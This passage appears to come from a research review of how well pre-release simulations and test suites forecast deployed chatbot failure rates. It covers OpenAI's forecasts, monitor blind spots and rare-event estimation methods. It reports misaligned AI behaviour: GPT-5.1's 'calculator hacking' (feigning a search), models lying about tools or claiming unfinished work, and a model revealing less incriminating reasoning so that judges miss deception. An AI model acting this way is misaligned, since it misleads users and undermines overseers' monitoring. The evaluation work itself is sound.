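Part of the simulation's error was a steady bias, which a developer might be able to remove. For harassment, replaying GPT-5.2 gave 37.6 per 100,000 when its real rate was 56.0, and the forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a similar factor. Instead of using the simulated rate directly, the developer could multiply GPT-5.2's real rate by the ratio of the two simulated rates:

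56.0 × 36.5/37.6 ≈ 54 per 100,000.

This is much closer to the measured 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5 was. Across the nine disallowed-content categories with published figures for both models, the same adjustment lowers the median error from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.25. This calculation was made in hindsight on only nine categories, and the adjustment helps only when the bias is similar for both models. The forecast for extremism remains 3.5 times too low.

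### Changes to the forecasts after release

The researchers preregistered their forecasts for GPT-5.4, filing the predictions and scoring rules before seeing the results. They filed the first version on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day. The update changed the forecasts but not the categories, the tests or the measurement period, which ran from seven to 21 days after release.

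The team therefore made the April forecasts without seeing the outcomes, but finished them after release. OpenAI's announcement simply calls the predictions preregistered, while the paper gives the full history and reports two mistakes that the team found after seeing the outcomes. One was in the suite-based forecasts and the other was in the record of GPT-5.2's production rates. The table gives the p-values at each stage.

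| Version | Simulation against no change | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after release, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The registered file gave GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was. Correcting this accounts for nearly all of the rise from 0.20 to 0.66. The other correction improved the suite-based forecasts. Both corrections counted against the researchers' own method, so they probably weren't adjusting the analysis to get a good result. They also say that the final comparison with Challenging Prompts should not be called confirmatory, although its p-value of 0.047 is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

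The first row is the relevant one for deciding whether to release a model, because OpenAI would have had only the March forecasts at that point. Those forecasts did not support either claim. The April improvements may well help with later models, but to show this, the team would have to finalize its forecasts before a release and not revise them afterward.

### Calculator hacking

The best and worst results both concern calculator hacking, a behavior that appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic across the four deployments.

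Deployment simulation can expose such a behavior without anyone writing a test for it. Users' ordinary questions trigger the behavior, so it appears when GPT-5.1 answers questions that users had asked GPT-5, even though GPT-5's own answers didn't show it. The researchers report that their automated audit of the simulated replies would have found the behavior before release. However, they ran the audit after release and consider the result limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behavior.

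The audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehavior. To calculate how common a missed kind could be, the researchers assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that they would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample. A behavior with a true rate of 1 in 35,000 would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and it would have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With ten such kinds, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%. If the assumptions hold, the researchers can be 95% confident that GPT-5.4 had no new kind of misbehavior more common than about 1 in 35,000.

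The assumption about the audit is doubtful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of a monitor for coding agents. Researchers removed the description of a known kind of misbehavior from the monitor's instructions and checked whether the monitor still caught it. Of the cases it had previously rated 3 on a severity scale from 0 to 4, the monitor would still have rated 95% at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3. OpenAI's staff mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. ChatGPT conversations are checked by a different monitor, but the test shows that software can flag an unfamiliar failure and still rate it too low for anyone to review.

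The largest error for GPT-5.4 also concerned calculator hacking, where the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a developer who trusted the forecast would have expected the rate to fall by about 85%, but it roughly tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

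### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because users' prompts changed after release. Williams and colleagues separated these by running one more simulation, in which GPT-5.4 wrote new replies in its own conversations from after the release. The overall error is then the product of two ratios:

real rate / forecast = (real rate / rate in own conversations) × (rate in own conversations / forecast).

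The first ratio compares the same model's failure rates on the same traffic, in the product and in the replay. If the replay reproduced the product exactly, this ratio would be 1 apart from sampling noise. The second ratio compares replays of the same model on newer and older conversations, so it measures the effect of changes in the prompts. These two effects can cancel out, so that if the replay doubles the failure rate and the older prompts halve it, the forecast is right by luck.

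For GPT-5.4, the replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is encouraging because a developer can improve the replay but can't control what users ask. The researchers suspect that most of the problem came from generating the simulated replies with different software than ChatGPT runs on, and they say they have since fixed this.

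A developer can do part of this check before release by rerunning the old model on its own past conversations and comparing the resulting rate with its known production rate. OpenAI published this comparison for GPT-5.4 in the GPT-5.5 system card. The two sets of rates sometimes differed significantly, and the company called the simulation "still experimental".

In the same card, OpenAI forecast that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies, or 56 per 100,000, would potentially violate the harassment policy. This figure applies to the model alone, and OpenAI expected a lower rate in the product because other safeguards operate there. That makes the forecast harder to check. If the production rate turned out to be 30 per 100,000, the safeguards might have stopped the other 26, or the forecast might have been too high.

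### Simulating tools for coding agents

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model takes actions. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls during a task to read files, run programs or send requests over a network, and the results depend on systems outside the conversation. Reconstructing the exact state of those systems is often impractical. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, such as a leak of sensitive data.

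Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model produce the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, choosing from tasks for which they had the full state of the code. The simulator had four aids:

- the original run, so that a repeated call could get the same result and past failures, such as a lost connection, could recur;
- a copy of the code from the time of the task, in which it could run commands;
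- a database of tool calls and responses from other conversations;
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5% when the simulator had all four, where guessing would give 50%.

A simulation can pass this test and still give the wrong failure rate. The researchers note that unexpected tool failures often lead a model to misbehave. Suppose a certain error message occurs in one real run in 500, but the simulator never produces it. Its absence would hardly affect how well GPT-5.4 can pick the real run, but the forecast would miss anything the new model does after seeing the message.

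Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own Codex tasks provides more direct evidence. It gave misbehavior rates similar to the real ones, with differences that OpenAI describes as "just about, within error bars". That supports the accuracy of the replay but doesn't test a forecast for a new model. The paper gives predicted rates for GPT-5.5 on coding tasks but no measured rates to compare them with.

OpenAI has nonetheless used the method in later safety reviews. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it estimated that 0.01% of replayed coding tasks would reach severity 3, the same as for GPT-5.4, and found none at severity 4. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and found roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison is easier to get right than a rate because a bias that affects both models equally cancels out, but it doesn't show how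 often either model misbehaves.

### Rare failures and new uses

A random sample of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million, but a product with 100 million conversations a week would produce about ten such failures weekly. OpenAI says that in its experiments it could not expect the method to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and it recommends red teaming and targeted tests for these. The skewed sampling described in the previous section could make rarer behaviors measurable, but only if the old conversations include some that would trigger them.

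Last month's conversations may not represent a new model's traffic, because people use a more capable model for new things. Suppose the new model can book travel, which the old one could not, and after release 2% of its uses are bookings, of which 1% fail. Those bookings add 20 failures per 100,000 uses, and replaying last month's conversations would reveal none of them.

Williams and colleagues respond that changes in users' prompts caused fairly small errors between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and that sampling the most recent weeks may reduce them further. They caution that this is not evidence of how large the errors would be after a large jump in what models can do. They are right to be cautious, because the four deployments were successive versions of one chatbot, released over about seven months.

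### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors don't have the developer's private logs, so the researchers also tried the method on WildChat. This raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehavior, they were right only 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, give a fuller account that includes two more OpenAI models. They found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the production rate. If an auditor measures 10 failures per 100,000 on WildChat, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

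For the six behaviors most closely connected to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, the errors were by one measure about 37 times as large as for the other categories. WildChat contains little agent use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Yet WildChat triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the same rate as real use, so even old, simple conversations can reveal a new model's faults.

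Outside auditors face another obstacle because they usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's judges use to decide, for instance, whether the model knew that a claim was false. When Williams and colleagues withheld this reasoning from the judge, the average error for misaligned behaviors on WildChat rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect varied by behavior, and Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty.

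Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For 11 of these models, the ranking could be compared with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.97. They offer two explanations. Ordinary conversations may reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as made-up facts. Under either explanation, a model's rank does not show how often it fails.

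An OpenAI judge might also favor other OpenAI models, which Sheahan and Carroll compare to marking its own homework. Using o3 as the judge instead changed the ranking very little, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out a shared preference.

### OpenAI graded its own forecasts

The main study has a similar weakness. OpenAI made the forecasts, chose the judges, counted the failures after release and published the comparison. In their defense, Williams and colleagues can cite their preregistration, corrections that counted against them, and OpenAI's earlier validation of the judges for its system cards. They also state that their rates count whatever the judges flag, and that the judges may be imperfect.

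Using the same judge before and after release makes the comparison consistent, but it can hide errors in the forecast. Suppose the true failure rate is 5 per 100,000 in the simulation and 15 in production, and the judge wrongly flags another 100 replies per 100,000 in both. The flagged rates are about 105 and 115, so the forecast appears to be within 10% of the measured rate, even though the true rate in production is three times the true rate in the simulation.

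As noted earlier, false alarms can't be common for extremism, but they could be common for fabricated facts, which the judge flagged in 322 of every 100,000 replies. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.5 system card that removing personal information from conversations may cause false alarms in this category, and may affect GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 differently. A person who checked a random sample of flagged and unflagged replies from both the simulation and production could measure the problem.

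Judges can also miss failures, especially deception, which they often detect by reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If a model deceives users as often as before but reveals less of it in its reasoning, the forecast and the production count will both fall and still agree.

No team outside OpenAI appears to have replicated the forecasts as of early October 2026. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), the nearest independent work, describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in simulation before customers use them. The bank's engineers could run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes, and they caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Most of their work went into connecting the simulation to the bank's systems. Any tool that would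 have changed a customer's records returned an invented response instead. Nubank uses the simulation to find faults and improve candidate agents, but it bases deployment decisions on results from real customers.

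## The view that failure rates at scale can be extrapolated from small suites

Hand-written suites and samples of real traffic are tiny compared with actual use. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). Most suites hold hundreds or thousands of prompts. OpenAI could not expect its simulations to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

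Suppose every message has a one-in-a-million chance of getting an unsafe reply. A suite of 1,000 messages would show no failures 99.9% of the time, while ChatGPT, at about 2.5 billion messages a day, would produce about 2,500 unsafe replies daily. By the rule of three, 1,000 responses without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate, which would allow up to about 7.5 million failures a day.

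Some researchers think they can forecast failures at scale from a small suite. They measure how likely each prompt is to cause a failure, then project how much the highest of these probabilities will rise as the number of prompts grows.

### What one response per prompt leaves out

Most tests collect one response per prompt and record a pass or a fail. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that one sampled response to it shows the unwanted behavior. For a single kind of failure, this is the f(x) from the first section. Prompts with elicitation probabilities of 0.01% and 20% will both usually pass a single test, although the second is 2,000 times as likely to cause a failure.

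Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much testing a single response per request can miss. They sent five open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public collection, without trying to get around the models' refusals. They took one "greedy" response to each request, in which the model always picks the likeliest next piece of text, and then 10,000 random responses.

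| Model | Harmful greedy response | At least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% of requests |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In the 74.0% figure for Llama-3.1-8B, a request that succeeds once in 10,000 tries counts as much as one that always succeeds, so the figure is not a failure rate. It does suggest that most of the requests the model seemed to refuse had a small chance of success.

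Some of these successes may be false alarms by the judge, which add up over repeated tries as they do in attack success rates. But the judge flagged a response to only 17.9% of the requests sent to Olmo-3-7B. If false alarms were equally common on every model, they could explain at most 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points.

Repeated sampling can also reveal differences between models that score similarly on ordinary tests. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, compared models on about 90 safety prompts. Some models that scored similarly with three responses per prompt had substantially different failure rates with more responses. Broadwater counts gibberish as a failure, so harmful content doesn't account for all of the differences.

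How much a developer gains from repetition depends on how the risk is spread. Suppose the overall failure rate is one in 100,000. If every prompt carries that same small chance, the developer can learn the rate by sampling a single prompt often enough. If one prompt in 100,000 fails every time and the rest never do, repetition adds nothing, and the developer needs hundreds of thousands of different prompts. In general, with μ as the average of f, the variance of a single pass-or-fail result has two parts:

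μ(1 − μ) = Var(f) + E[f(1 − f)].

If f is the probability that the model fails on a given prompt, sampling each prompt many times removes the variance due to randomness in responses, E[f(1 − f)], but not the variance between prompts, Var(f).

### Fitting a line to the riskiest prompts

A method from Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, deals with the variation between prompts. The team, from Anthropic and two academic institutions, wanted to forecast the risk from prompts so rare that a small suite would probably not include them. The method has five steps:

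1. Draw m test prompts and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Turn each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores. For each, record S, the share of test prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n and convert the score there back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

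Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, is the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns. In one, the Gumbel, log S falls along a nearly straight line at the high end. Jones and colleagues had only an informal argument for the Gumbel pattern here, so the case for it depends mostly on how accurate the forecasts were.

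A straight line on this scale means that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁴ and the highest is 10⁻³. The first estimates the highest probability among 100 prompts, and the second estimates it among 1,000. That tenfold increase lowers −log₁₀ p from 4 to 3, so each further tenfold increase multiplies it by three quarters.

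| Number of prompts | Forecast for the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

Running each of the ten riskiest test prompts once would produce at least one failure only about 0.3% of the time, so an ordinary test would almost certainly have missed the problem. But the forecast is that among 100,000 prompts of this kind, one would cause a failure about once in 50 tries.

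The probability for the worst prompt is not a failure rate in use. Jones and colleagues also use the line to forecast the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets one response:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

A developer who wants the deployment failure rate needs the average elicitation probability across real use.

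A small change in the slope can greatly change the forecast share of prompts above a threshold. On the line in the example, about one prompt in 100 billion would cause a failure at least half the time. If the ten prompts had given a factor of 0.70 instead of 0.75, the forecast would be one in 3 billion, and with 0.80 it would be one in 20 trillion. Jones and colleagues warn that their forecasts depend on chance in the test set, because only ten prompts determine the line.

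### How close the forecasts came

In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For four Anthropic models, Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of one specified harmful sentence rather than the probability of any harmful answer.

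The paper compares the method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table shows their average errors as factors, converted from a logarithmic scale.

| Quantity forecast | Error with the top-ten line | Error with the log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst prompt | factor of about 50 | factor of about 250 |
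| Share of prompts above a threshold | factor of about 6 | factor of about 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure | factor of about 20 | factor of about 330 |

The line's forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average multiplicative error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a typical factor of more than 1,000. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was less than two percentage points.

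The line's forecast for the worst prompt was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Jones and colleagues stress this difference because a low forecast gives developers a false sense of security. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so the line tended to overestimate. Overestimates can also do harm, by causing false alarms and sending auditors to the wrong places, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out.

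The forecasts were closer in a smaller experiment on actual responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Jones and colleagues sampled each prompt 100 to 500 times and checked whether the response contained a key term. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 when they assumed that the worst prompt in use would be no worse than the worst one in the test. The experiment extended to at most 10,000 prompts.

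Jones and colleagues also tried the method on prompts that asked for nothing harmful. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales, medicine and education. They then gave the same model these instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions on topics such as gaining power or resisting shutdown. For single questions, the method's average error was a factor of about 1.15, compared with 1.3 for the baseline. They caution that multiple-choice answers may not match what the model does in open-ended conversations.

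### The assumption that test prompts match real prompts

In all of these experiments, the "deployment" prompts came from the same generator as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that the test suite and deployment draw from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when the distributions differ. They hope that past queries will often represent future ones, and they suggest that developers build test sets from earlier usage or a small beta test. But future queries may differ from past ones, because attackers adapt to a model and users find new uses for it.

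The experiments also covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set. One day of ChatGPT messages is 2.5 million times larger than a test set of 1,000 prompts.

The choice of prompts affects the line. Pernice and Aranguri (2026) observe in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* that the pattern may reflect the mix of prompts in a dataset more than the model's behavior. If the developer in the earlier example adds 9,000 harmless prompts to the original 1,000, the ten riskiest prompts stay the same, but the riskiest one is now one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000. The forecast for 100,000 prompts falls from 2.1% to 0.56%, although the model has not changed.

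Even a fair random sample can mislead if a rare kind of input is much more dangerous than the rest. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* gives the probability that a test misses such a kind entirely while users encounter it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) lets ε be its share of use, m the number of test inputs and N the number in deployment. The probability is

(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ].

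If one in 100,000 inputs is of a rare kind, a test of 1,000 inputs has a 99% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of a million inputs would contain about ten on average. A line fitted to a test that misses them describes only the common inputs, and its forecast will be too low if the rare ones are worse than the line predicts. If one or two rare inputs do get into the test, they can change the fitted line sharply, so two equally fair samples could give very different forecasts.

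### Measuring very small elicitation probabilities

Jones and colleagues mostly avoided repeated sampling because it requires so much computation. If a prompt causes a failure once in 10,000 responses, a developer would need about a million responses to measure that probability to within 10%. Several groups have looked for more efficient methods, using ideas from the study of rare events.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested an early version of this approach in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, using trained agents in simulated driving and humanoid control. Random testing can miss an agent's failures entirely, so they used related but less robust agents to learn where failures occur. They concentrated their tests on those situations and corrected for the selection to keep the estimated failure rate unbiased. They report finding failures and estimating failure rates orders of magnitude faster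 than with standard testing.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies the chance that a random input makes a particular token, or piece of text, the model's top choice. Importance sampling over inputs did best, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* notes that it requires the exact probability of every input. Researchers can specify those probabilities for synthetic text but not for what ChatGPT's users will type. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling also often finds no input that triggers them, so its estimate falls to zero.

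Angell and colleagues avoid the need for input probabilities by fixing the prompt and sampling over responses, whose probabilities the model itself supplies. They draw k responses from a version of the model made to fail more often. Each harmful response then gets a weight, its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one:

estimated elicitation probability = (1/k) Σ (original probability / altered probability) × h,

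where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. This is the same correction that the reweighting view applies to inputs. Suppose the altered version gives 200 harmful responses in 1,000, and each is 2,000 times as likely under the altered version as under the original. The estimate is 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. Direct sampling would take 10,000 responses, on average, to produce a single failure.

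In the paper's experiments, this method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside auditors can't use it on most commercial models.

The method can also fail if the altered version goes wrong in different ways from the original. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found an example in a test of whether a model writes secure code. For one task, the reweighted estimate was less than 2% of the failure rate they had counted directly, because the altered version hardly ever wrote the insecure programs that the original sometimes wrote.

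Their alternative, ALE, measures the failure rate in a version that fails often, estimates how quickly the rate changes as the version moves closer to the original, and extrapolates back. On the same task, its estimate was about 30% too high. Across 41 test cases, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count, including for failures as rare as a few in 100,000. But when ALE was applied on the same task to a version of the model from earlier in its training, its estimate was five times too high, while reweighting was much closer. All the tests used short pieces of code and versions of one model, Qwen3-8B.

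Pernice and Aranguri extrapolate similarly, but from several altered versions. On another model, Qwen 3 4B, they report needing up to 30 times fewer responses than direct sampling. They judged the method by how well it separated requests that succeed at least once in 100,000 tries from those that never do, which doesn't show how accurate the estimated rates are.

Liu and colleagues sample from the original model rather than an altered version, pausing at intervals to compare the unfinished responses. They duplicate those that seem to be heading for a failure and drop some of the others, adjusting the weights so that the total probability stays the same. Poor guesses about which responses are heading for failure make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

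On three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, their average estimates differed from the directly measured rates by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method with the same number of samples. These failures were not especially rare, occurring in 0.25% to 3.8% of responses. In a test on a tiny story-writing model, where the true rate was about 1.2 in 100,000, the average of 40 runs was within 5% of that rate. But single runs varied by more than the rate itself, so a developer who ran the method once could get a very wrong estimate.

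### Reworded prompts and unrepresentative suites

These newer methods estimate the elicitation probability of a given prompt, which may be a poor guide to the probability for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewording often changed the elicitation probability by orders of magnitude. In an extreme example, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of answering a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the riskiest of the 25 rewordings.

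A suite with one wording per request can badly misstate the risk, even if the developer measures that wording perfectly. Angell and colleagues show that measuring many wordings helps. They put 30% of the 7,725 reworded prompts in a test set and used them to forecast the worst elicitation probability among the rest, with good results. But they split the prompts at random, so the test set contained seven or eight rewordings of a typical request. The remaining prompts were mostly new wordings of requests already in the test set, and forecasting those is easier than forecasting what users will ask next month.

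Better measurement does not correct for an unrepresentative choice of prompts. If OpenAI knew exactly how likely each prompt in its difficult suite on sexual content was to make GPT-5.2 fail, the model's failure rate on the suite would no longer depend on the luck of single responses. OpenAI could also try to forecast the highest failure probability among a million prompts of the same kind. But the average would still be around 3.9%, or about 44 times the rate in real use, because the suite would contain the same difficult prompts.

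Extrapolation can correct for a suite's small size and for the randomness of responses. To turn the result into a failure rate, a developer also needs to specify the population of prompts it describes. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes this point about searches for extreme failures, which show where a model fails but not how probable those failures are under an independently specified distribution of prompts.

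A developer could supply that distribution by measuring elicitation probabilities on conversations drawn at random from recent traffic. Jones, Angell, Reichherzer, Liu and their colleagues, and Pernice and Aranguri, all used synthetic prompts or existing benchmarks instead. With accurate elicitation probabilities for 200,000 real conversations, a developer could detect a failure that has a one-in-10-million chance of occurring in each conversation. The developer would still probably miss a failure that occurs only in a kind of conversation that makes up one in 10 million conversations.

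## Whether a difficult suite bounds the failure rate in use or predicts which way it will move

A developer without a sample of real traffic can still make two modest claims for a suite of hard prompts. One is that the model fails no more often in real use than on the suite, because users mostly ask for easier things. The other is that a model with a better score than its predecessor will fail less often in use. Neither claim gives a failure rate, but the first would let a regulator treat the suite failure rate as a worst case, and the second would let a developer use the score to check whether an upgrade made the product safer.

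Readers could take some of OpenAI's published scores as evidence of which way the failure rate in use will move. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), error rates on the Challenging Prompts do not represent average traffic, but the suite helps the company measure continuing progress. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from production and red-teaming, and calls it "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". A reader could easily take this careful wording to mean that ordinary users will meet fewer failures.

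### What each claim assumes

In the notation of the first section, the upper bound is the claim that the failure rate in use, Σ p(x) f(x), is no larger than the failure rate on the suite, Σ q(x) f(x). It holds if the inputs that the suite over-represents are, on average, at least as likely to cause a failure as the rest. This is usually a safe assumption for a suite about a single topic. For example, most messages to a chatbot have nothing to do with sex, and hardly any of those lead to a sexual reply. The bound also requires the same definition of failure on the suite and in use, and it covers only the kinds of failure that the suite's judge checks for.

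The claim about direction needs more. If the old model has failure chances f₁ and usage p₁, and the new one has f₂ and p₂, the change in the deployment failure rate is

Σ p₂f₂ − Σ p₁f₁ = Σ p₁(f₂ − f₁) + Σ (p₂ − p₁)f₂.

The first sum on the right is the effect of the new model on the old mix of uses, and the second is the effect of the change in use. The suite instead measures Σ q(f₂ − f₁), the effect of the new model on the suite's own mix.

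If the new model is at least as safe as the old one on every input and people use it as before, neither the failure rate on the suite nor the rate in use can rise, whatever the suite contains. But retraining often helps on some inputs and hurts on others, so the two rates can move in opposite directions, as they did for the retrained chatbot in the worked example. The claim that a suite predicts the direction of change in use therefore depends on improvements on hard prompts going along with improvements on ordinary ones.

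### How loose the upper bound is

Williams and colleagues list both rates for GPT-5.4 on nine topics.

| Topic | Suite failure rate | Production failures per 100,000 replies | Suite rate divided by production rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 146 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 182 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 276 |
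| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 351 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,230 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | none |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | none |

On seven topics, the model failed far more often on the suite than in production, so the bound held. But the ratio between the two rates varies by a factor of 20 across topics, so no single multiplier converts one rate into the other. Applying the ratio for sexual content to violence would predict about 280 violent replies per 100,000, when the measured rate was 13.7.

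A developer might also use the suite to decide which topic to work on first. For GPT-5.4, topics with high failure rates on the suite mostly had high rates in production too (rank correlation of about 0.8), but the relationship was weaker for GPT-5.2 (about 0.4). Violence had the second-highest failure rate of the nine topics on the suite for both models, but ranked fifth in production for GPT-5.4 and sixth for GPT-5.2.

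The two zeros don't refute the bound, because a model can pass every prompt in a small suite and still have a failure rate above zero. Working back from the published forecast for non-violent wrongdoing suggests that the suite had roughly 300 prompts on that topic. By the rule of three, passing all of them is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%, or 1,000 per 100,000. The measured rate of 11.4 per 100,000 is well below that.

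A limit of 1,000 per 100,000 is also almost useless, because it would allow about 90 times as many failures as GPT-5.4 produced. To lower the limit to 11.4 per 100,000, OpenAI would need a model that passed all of about 26,000 hard prompts on non-violent wrongdoing. The next model may also fail prompts that earlier ones passed. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all passed every extremism prompt, but GPT-5.5 failed 7.5% of them, according to scores OpenAI published in April 2026.

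The bound may not hold for someone who often talks about the topic being tested. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.05% of messages, or 50 per 100,000, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. In roughly the same months, Williams and colleagues counted 5.6 unsafe self-harm replies per 100,000 for GPT-5. If all of those unsafe replies were to such messages, the model failed on about 11% of them, compared with 5.1% on the suite.

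This comparison is rough because the 0.05% covers ChatGPT as a whole, the 5.6 covers only its reasoning model, and the definitions differ. One false alarm in every 50,000 replies would also account for 2 of the 5.6. The bound may still hold for people discussing suicide, but these figures give no reason to assume that it does.

### Whether a better score means fewer failures

Nine topics and three upgrades, from GPT-5 through GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, give 27 cases for testing whether the suite predicts the direction of change. Williams and colleagues found that the suite and production rates moved in the same direction in 16 of them. Of the 13 cases where the production rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the two moved in the same direction in 7. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 20 of the 27 cases and in 12 of the 13 with larger changes.

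Three of the suite's misses concern extremism. All four models passed every prompt on that topic, so the suite gave no prediction, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as an error. Across the four models, the production rate went from 0.1 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6 per 100,000. The first change was about 18-fold. The earlier rates rest on very few cases, but 4.6 per 100,000 in a sample of 700,000 is about 32 cases, so the last increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

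Leaving out the ties raises the suite's record to 16 of 24, and to 7 of 10 for the larger changes. Coin flips would get at least 16 of 24 right about 8% of the time.

Even that probably overstates how well the suite predicts, because its predictions were not independent. The suite failure rate rose on all eight remaining topics from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, then fell on all eight from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. Production rates were mixed both times, rising on four of the eight topics in the first upgrade and three in the second. The suite results may reflect one general change in how strictly each model treated hard prompts, which would make the predictions right only for topics where the production rate happened to move the same way.

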